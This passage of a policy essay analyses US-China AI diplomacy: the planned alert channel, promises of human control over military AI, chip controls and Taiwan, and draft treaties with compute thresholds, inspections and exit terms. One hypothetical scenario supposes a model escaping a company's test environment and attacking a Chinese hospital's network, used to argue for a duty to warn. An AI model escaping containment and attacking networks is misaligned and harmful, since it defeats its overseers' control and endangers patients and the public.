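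In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover testing methods as well as the channel, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

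These gaps would matter in an emergency. Suppose a model escapes from an American company's test environment and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. The company may notice first but not want to tell anyone. If it does tell the US government, officials still have to decide whether warning China would reveal too much about what the model can do. By then the hospital may have traced the attack to an American data centre, and Chinese officials may think it was deliberate. A rule written beforehand, such as a duty to warn within hours of any attack on the other country's networks, would leave officials less to argue about.

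### Two governments or 193

The UN resolution of August 2025 also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all 193 UN members. The resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The Dialogue gives countries without frontier AI companies a place to speak, but it has no power to make rules.

The United States is unlikely to give it any. In Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China has more to gain from a large forum because many governments there share its complaints about American chip controls.

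In 1963 American and Soviet diplomats privately agreed on the principles for space and then took them to the General Assembly. The same method could work for AI, because a text that neither leading country has accepted would not change what either builds. Other governments would have good reason to resent the method, as India did.

### Keeping humans in command

The Shenzhen meeting may have widened Biden and Xi's 2024 commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. The day after the meeting, Bessent told an interviewer that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

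Those are two different promises. If a general orders an attack and a drone then chooses its own targets, a human was involved in launching the operation but not in every decision. Using a drone this way would break the first promise but might be allowed under the second.

China has not publicly confirmed either version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records Xi's wish for AI to remain under human control but mentions no military commitment. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. By contrast, when the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, they first settled the wording and then each endorsed it publicly.

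A written version limited to nuclear weapons would be the easiest to finish. The United States, Britain and France made a similar statement about human control in 2022, and Russia is the largest nuclear power that has not made one.

Rules on AI in conventional weapons are harder to agree. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat, experts have two years to write a text, and the conference left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had wanted five years and a non-binding result, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The conference works by consensus, so either country could block a treaty. Armies in Ukraine already use drones with some autonomy, so this attempt comes later in the technology's development than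 the ban on bombs in orbit did.

### Chips, tariffs and Taiwan

China's commerce ministry said in September that China and the United States had held the first session of their AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Using the trade talks let the dialogue start quickly because officials were already meeting, but a tariff dispute could now interrupt the discussion of AI accidents. The two leaders still have to settle a tariff truce, probably at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

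Taiwan is a greater risk to the AI talks. Xi raised it at the Shenzhen meeting where AI was also discussed, and in July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks over US arms sales to the island. The Heritage Foundation (2026) wants Trump to say that such sales will not be "bargaining leverage in any negotiation with Beijing". If both governments took that view, the AI talks could continue despite an arms sale, but China has shown no sign of doing so.

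Chip controls have already been part of wider bargaining. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes a mutual de-escalation in which Washington eased some controls on AI chips and Beijing suspended its own controls on rare earths until November 2026. Then, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips were still open when the leaders parted.

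Some Americans want to keep AI talks tied to export controls. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire doubts Beijing's good faith and recommends narrow talks combined with "maximum pressure" on export controls. He may be right about Beijing's intentions. But the Soviet demand that foreign bases close delayed a ban on orbital weapons for years, and China could respond to American pressure by refusing to talk until the controls end.

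The United States and China can keep chips out of the talks more easily for some agreements than for others. An alert channel or a promise about nuclear launches would work the same whatever chips China can buy, but inspectors would enforce a limit on training by tracking chips. China would probably expect the United States to sell it chips once it joined such an agreement, and Washington would worry that China might buy them and then leave. The two governments could reduce that worry by allowing deliveries only to data centres under inspection.

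### A limit that does not settle who leads

Governments could put aside their claims in Antarctica because nothing they built there while the treaty was in force would count legally toward a claim. No treaty clause can do the same for AI, because a company that spends five years improving its methods will be stronger at the end, whatever the treaty says about its legal position.

Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that developers who expected a limit on computing power to lapse on a known date could use the time to prepare for a larger effort afterwards.

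Governments can leave open the question of who is entitled to lead in AI. The United States and China could accept the same limit on new training, keep the models they already have, and state that neither accepts the present ranking as permanent. The draft on superintelligence lists the loss of the American lead among its costs, but Chinese officials might still object that the United States would keep better models for years.

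### States outside the first agreement

According to the draft, a deal between the US and China without global enforcement would hold only until the next closest country caught up, probably in a couple of years. The draft agreement would therefore try to bring in every state. States that joined could get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that refused could face sanctions, visa bans and export controls. Members could also disrupt a dangerous project if they had to. These measures go further than the Antarctic founders' promise, which was only to make "appropriate efforts" against outsiders.

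Under the draft, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit others. The council would start small because the rules may need changing quickly, and that would be harder if many states had to approve each change. This reason is sensible, but excluded governments will ask who decides which uses of AI count as safe and who may sell them. Malaysia took its complaint about Antarctica to the UN over a similar question about minerals.

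The rule for who gets a vote would also affect what states do. The Antarctic rule encouraged some countries to build stations they hardly needed. If having large data centres earned a state a vote on AI, governments would have a similar reason to build them. A better test might be whether a state has opened its facilities to inspection.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but Beijing would not sign a treaty with Taiwan's government. The negotiators would have to regulate the chips without making Taiwan a party, for instance through rules on buyers and on the foreign machinery that Taiwanese factories use.

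### Three designs for an agreement

Most proposals for limiting AI start by setting a threshold for the number of operations used to train a model. Scholefield and colleagues found international proposals that set it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. Their own design, a *conditional AI safety treaty*, would let developers exceed a threshold under strict oversight, while the draft on superintelligence would prohibit doing so. Martin and Kelly, who argue that mutual restraint is rational for both governments, published a third design in November 2026.

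| | Draft on superintelligence, November 2025 | Conditional treaty, 2025 | Martin and Kelly's part II, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | No new training above 10²⁴ operations, approval needed from 10²², and a ban on some research | Audits above a threshold, with power to pause development | Constraints on frontier development |
| Membership | The United States and China first, then every state | A network of national AI safety institutes | The United States and China at the centre |
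| Checks | Chip tracking, inspectors in data centres, interviews and whistleblowers | Audits of models, security and company management | Limits that outsiders can verify and audit |

The draft's threshold is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the draft would allow. The draft would also ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites. A group of 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so hiding one would not help a cheat much. But a hundred hidden groups linked together would need less than three weeks.

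The conditional treaty is less demanding, since companies could continue as long as they passed their audits. That should make it easier to sign but harder to apply, because the institutes would have to decide when a risk was unacceptable, using the same immature tests that make joint science difficult. Scholefield and colleagues list such institutes in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but not in China, and a network of American allies could hardly order a Chinese company to stop.

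Martin and Kelly start with the two governments that matter most and, as in the draft, focus on limits that each can check. A deal based on their reasoning would be at risk if either government came to think that winning alone was safe.

### Why the terms of exit matter

Governments will hesitate to sign a limit they cannot leave, but if any member can leave overnight, the limit gives the others little protection. Finke reviewed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that they mainly set out how a dissatisfied member could withdraw, and that none defined what would have to happen for its task to be finished.

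The draft on superintelligence includes conditions under which its restrictions might end. Among them are expert agreement that methods for controlling superintelligence work, strong safeguards against misuse, and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring. Finke thinks that experts and governments may disagree about whether such conditions have been met, and that a government that had to obey the experts might refuse to join.

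Finke instead recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This postpones the hardest question until governments know more, but it gives a member that wants to race a reason to reject every proposal. The Antarctic krill fishery lost its rule on spreading out the catch in much the same way.

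In extraordinary circumstances, a member could also leave earlier, on four months' notice. Finke is thinking of a country outside the agreement that suddenly gets enough chips to catch up. Builders have completed a frontier data centre in about four months, so the members would have time to respond before the outsider started training.

Four months' notice protects the members less well from each other. A departing country would already have its data centres, and with 10,000 H100s it could pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in three days. Notice would help only if inspectors stayed until the last day and the other members could restart their own training as quickly. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, partly because past withdrawals have caused so much trouble. For example, many governments still do not recognize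 North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Domestic rules and company promises

Sceptics can point out that national laws and company policies already exist, while the treaties are drafts. The European Union places special duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have tested their models for some dangerous capabilities and written policies for acting on the results. A legislature or a company can also change its rules much faster than dozens of governments can amend a treaty. Recent diplomacy supports McBride and Thierer's view that American leadership does more for safety than a treaty would. Two years of meetings between presidents have produced short statements, a dialogue and a channel without published rules.

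The sceptics are probably right about most everyday harms, since a government can require a company to test a chatbot without China's consent. They are less convincing about a race between states. The EU's law does not cover military AI, companies can weaken their own policies when a competitor pulls ahead, and American law does not bind a laboratory in Shanghai.

An agreement would still depend on domestic rules. For example, the US government can only use the alert channel to pass on what American companies tell it. California passed a law in September 2025 that required large developers to report critical safety incidents, but to the state's emergency office rather than to the federal officials who deal with China.
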